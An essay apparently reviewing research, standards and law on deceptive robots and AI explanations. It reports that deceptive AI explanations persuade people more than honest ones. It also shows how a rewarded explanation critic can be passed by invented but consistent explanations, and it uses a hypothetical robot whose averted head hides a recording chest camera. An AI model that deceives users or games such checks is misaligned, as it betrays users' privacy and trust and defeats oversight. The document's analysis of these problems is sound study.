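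Deliberately false explanations are more worrying. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,199 people rated news headlines before and after an AI system classified each one as true or false and explained why. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, for both true and false headlines, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

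Engineers are trying to tie robots' words more closely to their actions. Wu and colleagues tested a method in simulation that chooses movements to fit the robot's written plan. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check a driving model's reasoning at five points, including whether its description fits the camera image and whether its path fits its stated reason. They then rewarded the driving model for passing the checks. By their measure, its explanations were 18% more faithful than those of a model trained only to follow better paths, and 4% more faithful than those of a model trained to match its words to its actions. Their driving model also responded better when the researchers edited rare events into the scene.

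An invented explanation that happened to be consistent could pass all five checks, as a faithful one would. Rewarding a model for passing them therefore carries some of the same risk as rewarding a robot arm for appearing to succeed.

A true explanation can also leave out what matters. The robot in the bedroom could truthfully reply that it had turned its head because its owner was undressing, without mentioning the other camera unless she knew enough to ask about it.

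### Reminders that it is a machine

Reminders are meant to correct the belief that a robot has feelings or understands its user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of reminder that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has discussed for chatbots. A short introduction could explain the system's limits, users could regularly adjust its personality settings themselves, or the chatbot could occasionally drop its role and state that it is an AI system. Freire and colleagues warn that people may keep responding as if to a person even when they know the facts. They cite a study in which students found the voice assistant Alexa more intelligent, and felt closer to it, after a week of programming workshops. The robot lecture that raised InStance scores also supports this warning.

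More specific information can change how children see a robot. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 children aged eight and nine spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked, for instance that somebody had put the story into its computer beforehand. With the others, she talked about unrelated matters such as fairy-tale characters. The children who heard about the robot's limits saw it as less alive and less like a human, and trusted it less.

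Reminding users that a robot is a machine doesn't help them work out what it is for. Suppose an owner wonders whether her robot only tidies or also collects data to sell. The robot could truthfully say "I am just a machine" in either case. Because the reminder is equally likely under both goals, it gives her no evidence about which one the robot has, and neither does a day of ordinary tidying. The reminder might even mislead her if she took "just a machine" to mean that nobody was watching.

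### Signs of recording and remote control

A light or shutter corrects a false belief about whether a sensor is working, as when the bedside robot turns to the wall and covers its lens. A physical cover is better evidence than a light controlled by software, because a programmer can switch off the light and leave the camera on. Engineers can reduce that risk by wiring the light to the camera's power supply.

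A shutter or light has to be on the camera that the robot is using. A shutter over the robot's eyes would make its averted head more convincing, but the camera in its chest could still record. A light on the chest would reveal that camera if the owner noticed it, but a robot that navigates by camera would have the light on whenever it moved, and she might soon stop paying attention. The light also wouldn't show whether the robot deletes images after using them or sends them to its manufacturer. She would need a separate signal for storing or transmitting.

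Showing users that a person is controlling a robot corrects the belief that it is acting on its own. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports an experiment with 168 children aged seven to ten, in which a person controlled a Nao robot either openly or in secret. Children who knew about the operator thought the robot was less autonomous and less human-like, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. A similar notice on a home robot would help a visitor who arrives while someone is remotely controlling it to do a chore, though she would still not know who the operator was or what else that person could see.

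### Naming whom the robot serves

The most direct remedy for masked intent is to tell people whom the robot serves. Babel and colleagues propose that a robot and its user discuss this before they start. The conversation would cover who has a stake in the robot, what objectives they agree on, which methods the robot may use and what could go wrong. It would include example scenarios so that users don't consent automatically. Babel and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal assumes designers mean well, and they have not tested it.

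Such a conversation could alert the owner to a possibility she would not have guessed from watching the robot. If the robot told her that its maker keeps footage from the chest camera, even while the head is turned, she would know to leave the room. But naming a company may not be enough. The voucher company's logo on Pepper's tablet did not make people noticeably warier of the robot's advice. They may have needed to hear what the company gained when they followed it.

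Designers could put some of this information in the prompts of robots that talk through a language model. Ashok and colleagues propose a prompt template with eight parts, including the robot's sensors and limits, its handling of private data, and what it discloses about being artificial. A robot with an accurate prompt like this could answer a question about its chest camera. The template has no part that states whom the robot serves, but designers could easily add one. Guests who arrived after a conversation about these things would still miss what the robot had said.

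### Inspecting the software and the data

All of these remedies depend on the maker telling the truth. Freire and colleagues point out that providers know far more than users about a system's data practices and commercial aims. An independent inspector can reduce that advantage by examining the wiring, the program and the data that leaves the robot. The inspector could check whether the chest camera keeps recording after the robot averts its head, without having to establish whether anyone meant to deceive.

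Outsiders can do part of this without the maker's help. Security researchers, for example, found that Unitree's G1 was sending data to outside servers. But a record of transmissions can be hard to interpret. Suppose an owner thinks the probability that her robot collects data to sell is 0.05, and then finds that it sends large files every night. The probability of these transfers might be 0.9 if the robot collects data to sell and 0.3 if it does not, because manufacturers also collect data to find faults. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it collects data to sell rises to about 0.14. She would need to see the files or the contracts to be sure. Encryption may hide the files from her, but an inspector with access to the company's systems could look at them.

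Inspection is much better at finding a hidden camera than at finding a hidden objective. A software update can change the robot the day after it passes inspection. If the controller is a trained network, an inspector may be no better able than the maker to tell what goal it has learned.

### The case against full transparency

A robot tutor, therapist or companion may work partly because people respond to it as a social partner, and critics of full transparency fear that reminders would spoil this. Even Babel and colleagues, who favour reminders, accept that they may not suit a robot teacher or therapeutic companion. In a February 2026 opinion paper on chatbots, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague go further, arguing that compulsory reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated,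 according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

The experiments with robots give this worry partial support. In the study by van Straten and colleagues, children who learned about Nao's limits trusted it less but felt just as close to it. Openly controlling the robot remotely reduced neither trust nor closeness. But in another experiment, with 276 children, both fell when the robot described its own limits. The University of Amsterdam (2021) quotes van Straten as concluding that children may get the benefits of a bond with a robot without anyone "deceiving" them about what it can do. That is plausible, but these studies measured how children saw the robot and related to it, not whether they learned or recovered better.

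The loss of trust is also hard to count as a harm. Van Straten and colleagues defined trust as believing in another's benevolence and honesty. If Nao has no benevolence, a child who believes less in its benevolence may simply be better informed.

Adults have sometimes liked a robot more when it was open about its goals. People who saw R5's priorities on a phone found it livelier and friendlier, and visitors to the science centre tended to report more happiness and excitement when the screen was on, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. But an announcement would presumably have ruined people's enjoyment of the ice cream robot built by Kim and colleagues.

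The objection is strongest against repeated reminders that a robot has no feelings, and has little force against telling people where the cameras are, who receives the recordings and who pays for the advice. A robot tutor can stay in character throughout a lesson if the parents learned those facts beforehand. If a companion robot's benefits depended on hiding who buys its data, that would be a poor reason to keep the buyer secret.

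### Law and standards at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains two rules that bear on deceptive robots. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

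Babel and colleagues think that a system which claims to have feelings may already break these rules. The rules are harder to apply to the robot that turns its head away. Article 50 would give its owner no new information, because she already knows it is a robot. Article 5 might apply if the manufacturer added the head movement to make people relax in front of the camera and serious harm was likely. It would probably not apply if two teams had produced the effect by accident, and in either case somebody would first have to discover the camera. The EU's data protection law fits this case better, because it generally requires companies that collect personal data to tell people why they collect it and who will receive it.

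In the United States, New York requires operators of "AI companions" to tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice when a companion chatbot could mislead someone into thinking it is human, and further notices for minors. Freire and colleagues stress that both laws cover only particular kinds of AI interaction. A talking home robot might fall under them if its software met the definitions, but its owner would learn from these notices only that it was not a person.

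One of the Principles of Robotics, published in 2011 by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, is also that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users. Wortham and colleagues quote its remedy, that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Following this would again leave the camera hidden. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, is more useful here because it treats even unintentional deception as a hazard for designers to assess. A team that followed it would have reason to ask what owners infer from a turned head, and might find the problem before the robot went on sale.

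IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A care home could write one of these levels into its contract with a robot's manufacturer. Like BS 8611, the standard is voluntary, so the manufacturer would have to disclose the chest camera only if the contract required a level that covered what the robot records.
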